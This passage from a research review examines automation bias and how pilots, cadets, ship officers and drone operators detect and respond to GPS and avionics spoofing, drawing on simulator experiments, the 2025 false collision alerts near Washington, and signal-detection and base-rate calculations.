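We cannot tell from Skitka's numbers whether a student who obeyed a wrong instruction had looked at the gauge first. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tracked what participants checked. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and the student could accept the diagnosis or check it first. The readings needed for the check stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the computer could record which ones each student opened. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

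After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who followed the aid when it was wrong, only seven had failed to check it. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake. The timing of their clicks suggests why they missed it. Students who caught the mistake spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had before, as people do when numbers stop making sense. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace and seem to have stopped taking in what they read.

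Manzey and colleagues ran a follow-up with 88 new participants. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and the researchers then asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had left the check incomplete. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which is what they would have found if the aid had been right, although the actual reading was much lower.

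A poor memory for numbers could explain some of these answers, but it is probably not the main explanation, since only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble. Ten of the 11 students who failed did not notice that the readings contradicted the aid. The other noticed but followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Eleven people are too few to establish a ratio, but the result fits the attention account much better than the idea that people consciously choose the machine over their instruments.

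In a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, professional pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight computer's mode and still got the mode wrong.

The false memories also make accounts of real incidents less reliable. An officer who says he compared two instruments and found that they agreed may sincerely remember doing so. This could innocently explain why the chief officer of the Royal Majesty recalled that two navigation systems gave positions a mile apart, when the gap must have been far larger. For the same reason, a logbook full of completed cross-checks is weak evidence that anyone would have noticed a discrepancy.

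### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People learn how much to check from what happens when they do. Each time a check confirms the display, the effort looks wasted, and if they skip one and nothing goes wrong, the shortcut looks safe. The reasoning behind this is sound as far as it goes. A check is worth making if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the display is wrong, L is the loss that the check would prevent, and c is the cost of the check in time and attention. If engineers improve a system so that it errs once in 20,000 readings when it used to err once in 20, the benefit of each check falls a thousandfold while the effort stays the same. An operator who then checks less is responding sensibly to experience. The trouble is that experience of honest faults gives an estimate of p that holds only as long as nobody is trying to deceive the system, and the operator may have no way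 of knowing when that has changed.

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, seeing the aid fail once made students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later. Half of the students saw it make a mistake at the start of the session, and the other half saw it work perfectly until the final test. In that test, nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97%, against 92% for the others). Their stated trust in the aid recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they did not check less.

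The length of the aid's clean record mattered less than the researchers had expected. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted its wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The theory predicts the opposite, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Two hours in a laboratory may also be too short to show an effect that takes months or years to develop at work. However, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

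People also skip more checks when checking takes more effort. In the first life-support experiment, students completed 98% of the steps when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Those whose aid carried out the repairs for them were the most likely to skip the intervention. The drop is modest, but the difference in effort is much larger for a ship's officer, who can glance at the spare GPS receiver in a second but needs several minutes to fix the position by radar. Of the two checks, only the radar fix can expose a false signal that has reached both receivers.

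### Soldiers and officer cadets

Most of this evidence comes from civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task, but they also tested members of the public, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, which the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

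People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers most often after AI advice, at 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The figures measure how readily people change their answers after advice, not how often they make errors, since switching to a correct suggestion improves an answer.

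The West Point study does give error rates. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did the same task, and Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They based the error rates on only the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
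|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds where its advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Agree minus disagree that AI is more accurate than people | −7 points | +27 points |

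The 8.3% and 18.2% are the figures to compare with other experiments, because they cover only rounds that contained an error. They are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The 95% intervals are wide, at about 4% to 12% for the cadets and 15% to 21% for the public, but they do not overlap.

The cadets changed their answers less often overall than the comparison group, whether the advice came from the AI or the analyst. They did so nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, whereas the comparison group changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the general public, but also more worried about its dangers.

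Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, and the cadets also differed from the public in selection, motivation, and test date. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also did not test for omission errors. Every participant who could change an answer had just received a suggestion, so nobody had to notice a problem unprompted, as operators usually must when sensor data is spoofed.

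### When people ignore the aid

People also reject good advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion, so operators do not simply believe whatever the screen shows. In the West Point study, algorithm aversion appears to be far more common than automation bias, occurring in about 45% of rounds in both groups, compared with 4% and 9% for automation bias.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Participants "rejected" correct advice in 45% of all rounds, but the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so they "rejected" it about nine times out of ten when it was correct. The count must include many rounds in which they had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

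A study of French aircrew gives clearer evidence of preference. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, asked 37 student military pilots and 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators to choose between two aerial images of a ground target. One image came from a soldier on the ground and the other from an AI-equipped drone, each with a stated reliability, and participants had five seconds to choose. When the stated reliabilities were equal, the operational aircrew chose the soldier's image 71% of the time. The students also preferred the soldier's image, but less strongly. The researchers had predicted that experienced crews would favour the AI.

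Both groups gave weight to the stated reliability, and the operational crews gave it more. They chose the soldier's image 89% of the time when he had the higher rating, but only 28% when the drone did. The experiment shows which source aircrew believe when they have little other information. It cannot show whether anyone was fooled, because neither image was the correct one.

The strongest evidence against automation bias among military personnel comes from Australia. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play the gunner of a remotely operated weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot an approaching stranger, who carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had labels like those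 that object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

Dobos and colleagues concluded that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to disregard the software. Disregarding it protects against wrong labels but also loses the benefit of correct ones. The study had 81 participants, so it could have missed a small effect, and the researchers warned against assuming that the result would hold in combat.

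The Australian result is consistent with the laboratory findings if people catch errors more readily when they can see the truth directly. A cadet watching a man raise a rifle does not need a label to interpret the scene. The life-support students had to open several readings and work out what they implied together, which the aid had already done for them. No single experiment has varied how directly people can see the truth while holding everything else constant, so this explanation remains a conjecture. If it is right, navigators and radar operators are likely to miss errors, because they see only the signal as processed by the machine.

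### From wrong advice to spoofing

None of these experiments involved an adversary, and the researchers made correct information available to anyone who looked. The figures therefore reflect whether people notice errors and, in some cases, whether they then distrust the automation. A student who accepts a wrong diagnosis, for example, may have missed the conflicting information or seen it and trusted the diagnosis anyway. The figures do not measure how often spoofing leaves a clue.

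These experiments made errors easier to catch than they would be at sea. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so if the monitor disagreed with a gauge, the monitor was wrong. A ship's officer whose radar disagrees with GPS has to consider that the radar may be at fault. Errors were also frequent, with the monitor silent or mistaken in 12 of Skitka's 100 events, whereas a crew may go years without encountering a false signal. In the life-support experiments, the contradiction was obvious once a student noticed it, but a slow drift in a ship's reported position can look like the effect of an ocean current.

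The life-support aid failed at a point fixed in advance, but an attacker spoofing a ship's GPS can wait until the ship enters a crowded channel at night, when the officer has little attention to spare. Comparing displays may also make the officer more confident in the false position if they all rely on GPS.

Other differences favour the operator. A gauge in Skitka's simulation stayed in the red for ten seconds, whereas a spoofed ship may sail for hours, giving its crew many chances to notice. Professionals also know their equipment far better than a student does after a few hours of practice, and they have more to lose. A warning may help too. Students who had already seen the aid fail then missed only 4.5% of errors, and sailors entering the Strait of Hormuz may be similarly alert because they know that other ships have lost GPS there.

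That 4.5% should be interpreted cautiously, however, because those students had seen the aid make a similar mistake in the same session. Being told that an instrument can be wrong is much less effective. All of the aided students in both laboratories had been told this, and many still followed the wrong advice. A crew that has experienced jamming has learned to expect a blank screen, which may do little to prepare it for a false position that looks steady and plausible.

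Operators also need to catch errors without rejecting correct information, and the life-support experiments measured both. In the first experiment, 57% of students with an aid caught its one mistake. They also almost never rejected a correct diagnosis, since close to 100% of their repairs were right when the aid was right. They could catch errors with almost no false alarms because they could check the aid against information that was certainly true. Warned soldiers without such a source might well catch more errors, but they could do so by doubting everything, and neither the cadet studies nor the French study can show whether that would happen.

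The cadets tended to trust well-tested systems more than untested ones, and the operational French crews did much the same with stated reliability. This is good practice in general, but it does not protect against spoofing. A GPS receiver with a long record of accuracy processes a false signal as well as a real one, so an operator can be right that the receiver is reliable and still be shown a wrong position.

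## How pilots respond to false cockpit signals

A pilot who notices that something is wrong still has to work out which source to stop trusting. Cockpit instruments share data, so the one behaving oddly is not always the one receiving the false signal. Pilots are a good group for studying this third step of the chain because they regularly practise handling faulty equipment. An attack can look very much like a fault, so that training could help or mislead them.

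### Why an attack looks like a fault

Stefano Grazioli, an information systems researcher who studied how people detect internet fraud, described detection as a sequence. A person first encounters a cue that contradicts what they expected, then forms hypotheses to explain it and tests these against other information. They recognise a deception only if deception is one of the hypotheses and survives the tests.

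Suppose a display shows an aircraft ten miles north of its planned route. The crew may have mistyped a waypoint, or a receiver may have failed. Pilots have trained for both problems and know how to check for them. If a failed receiver seems to explain everything on the display, they usually stop looking for other causes. Pilots who never consider an attack cannot find evidence of one, because they interpret everything they see as evidence for or against some kind of fault.

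Mistaking an attack for a fault is often harmless, but it matters when the two call for different actions. For example, a pilot who thinks one GPS receiver has failed may switch to the other, which won't help if the same false signal has reached both.

### Three attacks on airline pilots

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) ran the fullest test of trained pilots, reported in *A View from the Cockpit*. They recruited 30 pilots who held, or had recently held, an Airbus A320 qualification. Each pilot flew four simulated half-hour flights alone, while an experimenter pressed buttons on request and acted as air traffic control. The first flight was for practice, and each of the other three contained a different attack.

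One attack falsified the glideslope, a radio beam that guides a landing aircraft down at the correct angle, usually three degrees. The simulated attacker transmitted a copy that led to a point 2.05 kilometres too far along the runway. An aircraft following it descends at the normal rate, but is too high throughout by

h = 2,050 m × tan 3° ≈ 107 m

or about 350 feet. No alarm sounds. The pilot can discover the error by comparing height and distance with the approach chart, or by looking at a row of lights beside the runway. These show two red and two white on the correct path, and four white when the aircraft is much too high.

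All 30 pilots noticed a problem before landing. Four could see the runway well enough to correct their path and land. The other 26 broke off the approach, at an average height of 930 feet and 1.1 miles from touchdown, with little more than a minute left. Many said that everything had seemed fine until the lights came into view. Because they caught the deception only when they had a source independent of the false signal, the same pilots would probably have caught it later in fog, or not at all. Some said that a false glideslope leading to a point short of the runway would be far more dangerous than one leading too far along it.

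The 26 then had to land another way, and their choices show how precisely they had located the fault. Eight gave up only the glideslope and kept using the localizer, the beam that lines the aircraft up with the runway. Eleven abandoned the whole landing system because they could not tell which part was wrong. Nine of these used GPS, and two asked controllers for radar guidance. Of the remaining seven, six landed by eye and one used a radio beacon. All these methods worked, though three pilots needed a third approach.

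Another attack faked the presence of nearby aircraft. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works out whether they will come too close. It first alerts pilots to the traffic and then, if the danger grows, commands them to climb or descend. Pilots must obey these commands within seconds. The attack was set up to produce up to ten alerts per flight.

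Most pilots realised the intruding aircraft were false. The intruders moved strangely, controllers could not see them, and there were too many of them. Some pilots said they normally received at most one collision-avoidance command a year. But they did not know what to do, because they had no checklist for false collision alerts and the rules still required them to obey. All but one followed the commands for as long as the system issued them. After 4.5 false commands on average, pilots switched the system to a lower mode, which for most of them was one that announces traffic without issuing commands. By the end, 15 were in that mode and 11 had turned the system off. Four left it fully on, three of them because they judged lowering it too risky even though they thought the alerts were false.

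The last attack set off the ground proximity warning, which alerts a crew to pull up when the ground seems to be approaching too fast. The alarm sounded on the landing approach, about 500 feet above the ground. Twenty pilots climbed away at once, as they had practised many times. The other ten landed, seven of them having identified the alarm as false. On their second approach, 11 of the 20 who had climbed away switched the warning off, eight landed with it sounding, and one climbed away again before switching it off.

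| | False glideslope | False collision alerts | False terrain warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could expose it | Runway lights, heights on the chart | View outside, controllers' radar | View outside, known position |
| First response | 26 broke off, 4 corrected and landed | 29 obeyed the commands | 20 climbed away, 10 landed |
| Later response | 25 would not trust the glideslope again on that flight | 26 lowered the alert mode, including 11 who turned it off | 12 switched it off |
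| Felt the aircraft was less safe | 19 | 28 | 14 |

Every pilot handled all three attacks without a serious incident. This is the best result for human operators in the evidence so far, but the conditions favoured them. The pilots knew the study concerned cyber-attacks, though not which kind or when, and Smith and colleagues accepted that this might have made them more alert and produced a "best case" reaction. The weather was good enough for many pilots to check by eye. All of them met the attacks in the same order, so each had already experienced two by the last flight.

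In other ways the set-up made the task harder. Of the 30 pilots, 26 said that the simulator limited them to some extent, mainly because they had no second pilot, as they would in an airliner, and the controls were not those of an Airbus. More importantly, the researchers did not test how the pilots responded to genuine alerts, so the results give something close to a hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

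### Student pilots and the first guess

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, looked more closely at what pilots think has gone wrong. They tested 30 student pilots from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida in a simulator of a small Cessna. On one flight, false course and distance readings led towards the wrong airport. On another, in weather too poor to see outside, false readings overstated the aircraft's speed and directed it towards the neighbouring runway. On the third, the airspeed reading fell to zero soon after take-off.

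Beginners took 52 seconds on average to respond, students with a private licence or instrument rating took 47, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating took 42. The more experienced students spread their attention across more instruments, were more likely to radio for help when unsure, and were misled or lost control of the aircraft less often. The ten-second gap between the least and most experienced groups is suggestive at best, because the three groups contained only seven, 14 and nine people, and the published significance test uses a threshold that does not fit three groups totalling 30 people.

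The students could respond quickly without understanding the problem. On every flight, all 30 appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Grazioli's model predicts that people who have practised for faults and seldom think about attacks will make this assumption. Durieux and colleagues also saw students at every level look for evidence that supported their first guess. However, a single observer judged this by watching the students and marking "yes" or "no", and the researchers treated these marks as exploratory.

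The students' first guess, a failed instrument, was the most likely explanation on the two of three flights that included a false airspeed. Aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, so a false satellite signal would not make the reading drop to zero. The study is therefore better evidence of how pilots reason about contradictory displays than of how they would respond to realistic GPS spoofing.

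The simulator also could not falsify the moving map, which kept showing the aircraft's true position. A student who compared the map with the main display could see the aircraft leaving its route, but a real attack might well have falsified both. However, the researchers left out alarms and air traffic control, either of which might have helped the students.

### What airline crews see

Airline crews now encounter GPS spoofing on ordinary flights. Most of it comes from states involved in regional conflicts, whose false signals reach passing airliners. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, put the number of affected flights at about 1,500 a day that summer, up from 300 earlier in the year. The workgroup found no case of deliberate targeting of a civil aircraft. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference*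 (April 2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, made the same assessment and still cited OPSGROUP for the growth in incidents.

Spoofing usually has obvious effects in the cockpit. Jamming often comes first, and then the reported position jumps, typically by 60 to 200 nautical miles or more. The cockpit clock may change to another date, the wind reading may become impossible, or the autopilot may turn the aircraft without warning. However, no indicator identifies these effects as spoofing.

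Controllers told the workgroup that aircraft leaving airports such as Larnaca, Tel Aviv and Beirut regularly strayed from their departure routes, sometimes towards restricted areas, and that the crews were often unaware until someone on the ground told them. The controllers could see the error because their radar did not depend on the aircraft's GPS.

One reason is the flight management computer, which combines several sources into one position. Newer versions favour whichever source appears most accurate, and a spoofed receiver can report high accuracy. The computer may then reject signals from ground radio beacons because, measured from the false position, the beacons are too far away to be the right ones. This removes some of the independent sources that would have exposed the false signal. Many newer inertial systems, which track an aircraft's motion, also take corrections from GPS, so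 false GPS data can cause errors in them too.

On many airliners, pilots who correctly distrust GPS can only partly stop using it. They can set the flight management computer to ignore the GPS receiver, but the receiver keeps sending false data to other equipment, including the terrain warning system and sometimes the weather radar. OPSGROUP found that many pilots believed this setting turned the receiver off.

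The terrain warning system causes the most trouble. Modern versions compare the aircraft's position and GPS altitude with a stored map of the ground. They can keep using false values after the real signal returns, so a crew may hear "pull up" at cruising altitude, or on approach to an airport far from any spoofing. The crew can be almost certain that the warning is false at cruising altitude, but not near hills at night when they already doubt the GPS.

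Pilots have learned from false signals, though not always in ways that make them safer. OPSGROUP reported that false warnings had become so common that crews treated every warning with suspicion and reacted late. *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024), OPSGROUP's July announcement of the workgroup, said that crews were getting "used to ignoring" warnings they had once always followed.

The workgroup's advice is meant to make this distrust more selective. Where an airline's procedures allow it, crews can switch off the map-based warnings at cruising altitude. The older part of the system measures height with a radio altimeter, which GPS spoofing does not affect, so crews should obey its warnings without delay. This is sound advice, but a startled crew must recognise which part of the system raised the alarm. The altimeter is also vulnerable to other attacks, such as the one Smith and colleagues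 simulated.

OPSGROUP also proposed giving pilots a short time, perhaps five seconds, to evaluate a terrain warning before responding. The pause could prevent an accident at cruising altitude, where a sudden steep climb in thin air can stall the aircraft, but it could cause one near the ground. In an example from Smith and colleagues, an aircraft 500 feet up triggers the alarm if it is descending at 3,000 feet a minute. In five seconds at that rate, it would lose 250 feet, half its remaining height.

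The danger of spoofing is disputed. About 70% of the nearly 2,000 crew members who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their concern for flight safety as very high or extreme. Aviation-safety officials told The Wall Street Journal (2024) that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had not posed major safety risks. The survey attracted people who had experienced spoofing (74% had), so it doesn't represent the average pilot well. The officials were judging the harm up to that point, so their view is weak evidence about whether crews are slowly losing trust in a warning they rarely need.

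### The false collision alerts near Washington

On the morning of March 1, 2025, crews landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received collision alerts much like those that Smith and colleagues had simulated. For about three hours, TCAS warned of an aircraft just above them, and in at least eight cases it commanded them to descend. Nobody in the cockpits or the control tower could see such an aircraft, and none appeared on the controllers' radar. Three crews broke off their landings. A month earlier, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing everyone on board.

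According to New York magazine's *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?* (2025), the pilots quickly put their aircraft into a descent, as their training required, and almost as quickly realised that nothing was there. Most then continued to land. Visibility was good, controllers had radar, and crews could hear each other's reports over the radio. Even in these conditions, which were close to ideal for recognising a false alert, the false commands changed how the aircraft flew.

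*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the morning from radio recordings and data broadcast by the aircraft, and argued that the alerts were consistent with a deliberate cyber-attack. A fault in the aircraft was very unlikely, since two manufacturers had built them over 17 years and all of them showed the same intruder at nearly the same altitude. The reported distances did not fit a stationary object either. A real object would have had to fly beside each aircraft in turn, typically less than 400 metres away, without anyone seeing it. A transmitter on the ground that falsified its distance explained the data better. The paper estimated that the transmitter was about 900 metres from the centre of the restricted airspace around the Naval Observatory, where the vice-president lives.

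Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing on March 27 that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by improperly testing counter-drone technology. The Navy denied involvement, and the Secret Service denied testing any drone system. A government source then told New York magazine that the Secret Service had been testing equipment at the Naval Observatory without informing anyone. The agency's spokesman replied that it was reviewing the event to "ensure our systems do not interfere" with air traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had found the source and corrected the problem, but did not name the source. In an April letter cited by Longo and colleagues, a House of Representatives committee said that the FAA had traced the interference to Secret Service counter-drone equipment.

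Both accounts involve a transmitter on the ground near the Naval Observatory, and they differ mainly over who operated it and why. The evidence that it was Secret Service equipment is fairly strong, because the committee's letter, the magazine's source and the estimated location all support that explanation. Longo and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis could not identify the operator and noted that a hostile state might choose such a spot to cast suspicion on the US government, but no public evidence supports that possibility. It is also unclear why counter-drone equipment would imitate an airliner's transponder, since drones seldom carry TCAS, as the security researcher Ryan Gerdes told the magazine.

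Whatever the cause, the pilots had to decide whether to obey a command they suspected was false. Giacomo Longo told New York magazine that one crew ignored the command, and called this the most problematic thing that happened that morning.

### When the attacker wants disbelief

An attacker who wants to steer a ship onto rocks needs the crew to believe the false position. But an attacker who sends false alarms can gain even if the crew recognizes every alarm as false, because the crew may then ignore or switch off a working system. A pilot in Smith and colleagues' study called this "crying wolf".

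The effect is easy to calculate if a crew cannot tell genuine alerts from false ones. The share of alerts that are genuine is

g / (g + f)

where g is the number of genuine alerts and f the number of false ones. Suppose a pilot receives one genuine collision command a year and no false ones. Every command then deserves immediate obedience. If an attacker adds ten false commands, only one in 11 is genuine. The system detects real aircraft exactly as well as before, but each command now carries much less information.

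Obeying is still worthwhile as long as

share of genuine alerts × harm from ignoring a genuine one > harm from obeying a false one

A collision could kill hundreds of people, so obeying can be right even when almost every command is false. This is a good argument for the strict rule and for the choice of the three pilots who left TCAS fully on. But a sudden climb or descent in response to a false command can injure people who are not wearing seatbelts or bring the aircraft close to real traffic, and repeated alerts distract pilots from flying. Most of the 30 pilots concluded that the distraction had become the greater danger. Their judgement was reasoned, but it produced the result that an attacker of this kind would want.

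A pilot who switches off a false terrain warning has stopped relying on false data and would normally count as a success, but could still come to harm if a real hazard appears before the system is back on. Switching the warning off did no harm near the simulated airport, where the ground was mostly flat, but the same decision could be fatal in mountains at night.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used false alarms against airliners to erode pilots' trust. The loss of trust that OPSGROUP described was a side effect of spoofing aimed at other targets, and the Washington alerts probably came from equipment meant to protect officials. An adversary could still cause the same loss of trust deliberately, without making the false signals convincing.

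Pilots can keep more of their working systems by disregarding only the part they believe is false. Eight pilots did this by giving up the glideslope but keeping the localizer, and others stopped TCAS from issuing commands but let it continue announcing traffic. This works only if the pilot has correctly identified which part is false, and a more capable attacker might falsify both the glideslope and the localizer. Crews also have to remember to restore whatever they have switched off. OPSGROUP advised them to set a reminder for a point on the route rather than a time, because the spoofing may also have changed the aircraft's clock.

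## Telling real spoofing warnings from false ones

Operators are sometimes warned that their data may be false. A program monitoring a GPS receiver may report that the signal looks forged, or a controller may radio that something is wrong. The operator then has to judge whether the warning is right. This should be easier than noticing the problem unprompted, because the warning directs attention to the suspect source. But detectors also raise false alarms, and an operator who believes all of them will keep rejecting good data.

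### Drone operators with a map and a camera

*Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) measured how well people tell real spoofing warnings from false ones. In the study, 36 participants aged 19 to 34 supervised several simulated drones at once. A map showed where each drone's GPS placed it, and a camera on the drone showed the ground below. Participants steered the drones around hazards and counted road junctions in the camera pictures. Notices occasionally warned them that a particular drone might be under attack, which they could check by comparing the camera view with the map. If the camera showed a coastline where the map had a town centre, the drone was not where GPS placed it, and the participant could take control and send it home.

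Each participant completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six, and received 15 alerts in all, eight real and seven false. Participants judged 78% of the real alerts and 84% of the false ones correctly. They let more drones fly into hazards when they had six to manage, but their accuracy in judging alerts did not measurably fall. This is a good result for people with no special training in detecting spoofing, although 12 of them lost at least one drone to the simulated attacker.

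Participants who spent longer on the alerts were right less often. Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign that early decisions are better, but it may only mean that people who found the comparison difficult were slower and less accurate. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis by the same team, covered 641 location checks. Participants were wrong 15% of the time when they compared road patterns, 19% when they looked for distinctive buildings, and 20% when they looked for changes in terrain. Participants chose which features to look at, so the lower error rate for roads may only mean that roads were clearer in the easier cases.

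Every attack in this experiment came with a warning within 10 to 20 seconds of its start, so the 78% is not a catch rate for spoofing in general. Nobody had to notice an attack unprompted, which the officers of the Royal Majesty and many of the laboratory participants failed to do.

The attacker also could not falsify the camera picture, so every participant had an independent source that was certain to be right. The attacks were crude too, each turning the drone at least 30 degrees off course, while people can typically see a change of about two degrees. Elfar and colleagues pointed out that the operator's chance of being right depends on how different the true and reported places look, so slow drift would be harder to judge. A drone that has drifted 100 metres over a uniform suburb may send back almost the picture that the operator expects.

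### What a verdict of "spoofed" is worth

Two people can have the same ability to tell real alerts from false ones and still give different answers, because one is more willing to call an alert real. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, separates ability from willingness. Suppose that each alert gives the operator an impression of how badly the camera and map disagree. The impression varies even when GPS is right, since a junction can look different from the air than on a map. For false alerts, the impressions form a bell curve. For real alerts, they form another of the same width, centred on a higher value. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

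d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The drone operators' hit rate was 0.78. Their false-alarm rate was 0.16, because they wrongly called 16% of the false alerts real. So

d′ = z(0.78) − z(0.16) ≈ 0.772 + 0.994 ≈ 1.77

A d′ of zero would mean that operators were guessing. At 1.77, the curves for real and false alerts are well apart but still overlap, so operators can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alerts as real. At this d′, catching 95% of real attacks would mean calling about 45% of false alerts real. If operators called only 1% of false alerts real, they would catch just 29% of the attacks.

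What a commander needs to know is how often the operator is right after saying "spoofed". That depends on the base rate, here the share of alerts that are real:

P(real, given "spoofed") = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

where b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The table applies the drone operators' rates to different base rates.

| Share of alerts that are real | "Spoofed" is correct | "False alert" is correct |
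|---|---|---|
| 8 in 15, as in the experiment | 85% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 99.7% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row. If 100 of 10,000 alerts are real, the operator correctly identifies 78 of them but also calls 1,584 false alerts real, so about 19 in 20 "spoofed" verdicts are wrong.

The verdict still raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 5%. That is enough to justify an easy precaution, such as fixing the position by radar, but seldom enough to justify abandoning a mission.

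In the field, fewer than one alert in 100 can be real. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 alerts from a system in West Africa that warns controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. Experts judged 313 of them false. These were faults rather than spoofing, but a spoofing detector can also give mostly false alerts, because attacks are rare and the detector runs all the time.

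*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calculates how false alarms can outnumber real ones in software that looks for intruders in a computer network. Its example is a small network that logs a million events a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if the software flagged all 20, flagging one innocent event in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of them to be real, it could flag only one innocent event in 100,000.

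The table is based on the assumption that people judge alarms equally well whether real ones are common or rare. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested this with 51 people, mostly recruited from university computing courses. Participants decided which alarms about suspicious logins to pass on to a senior analyst, such as one person logging in from Seattle and Moscow within two hours. False alarms made up 50% of the alarms shown to one group and 86% of those shown to the other.

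The two groups passed on similar shares of the real alarms, with medians of 83% and 86%. But the median share of passed-on alarms that were real fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second, and the second group took about 40% longer. Layman and Roden suggested that people who see few real alarms may not learn to recognise them, or may pass on doubtful cases to be safe. Most of the fall can be explained more simply, because a smaller share of the second group's alarms were real. If someone passed on 80% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones, 80% of the alarms they passed on would be real in the first group and 39% in the second.

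That supports using the same rates down to a base rate of about one in seven. At one in 100, they probably overestimate how well operators perform. Layman and Roden cited a 2018 experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails when only 1% were malicious. If the same happened to drone operators, they would catch fewer than 78% of real attacks.

### A controller's warning in the cockpit

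A warning from a colleague is often less specific than a notice about one drone. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) studied a very vague warning in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* They put 21 pilots in a flight simulator and told them the experiment was about cockpit design. The pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand, using a radio beacon to navigate. A needle in the cockpit points towards the beacon and swings round when the aircraft passes over it. The pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before the beacon.

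For ten of the pilots, the researchers made the needle swing while the aircraft was still eight miles away, as if it had already passed the beacon and missed its turn. A pilot could discover the error by checking other beacons or descending below the clouds to see the ground. The other 11 pilots had a genuine signal. Every pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, a controller said that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack that might have compromised your systems", then cleared it to land and banned further radio contact.

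| | Turned too early without a warning | Turned too early with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False beacon signal | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Genuine beacon signal | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

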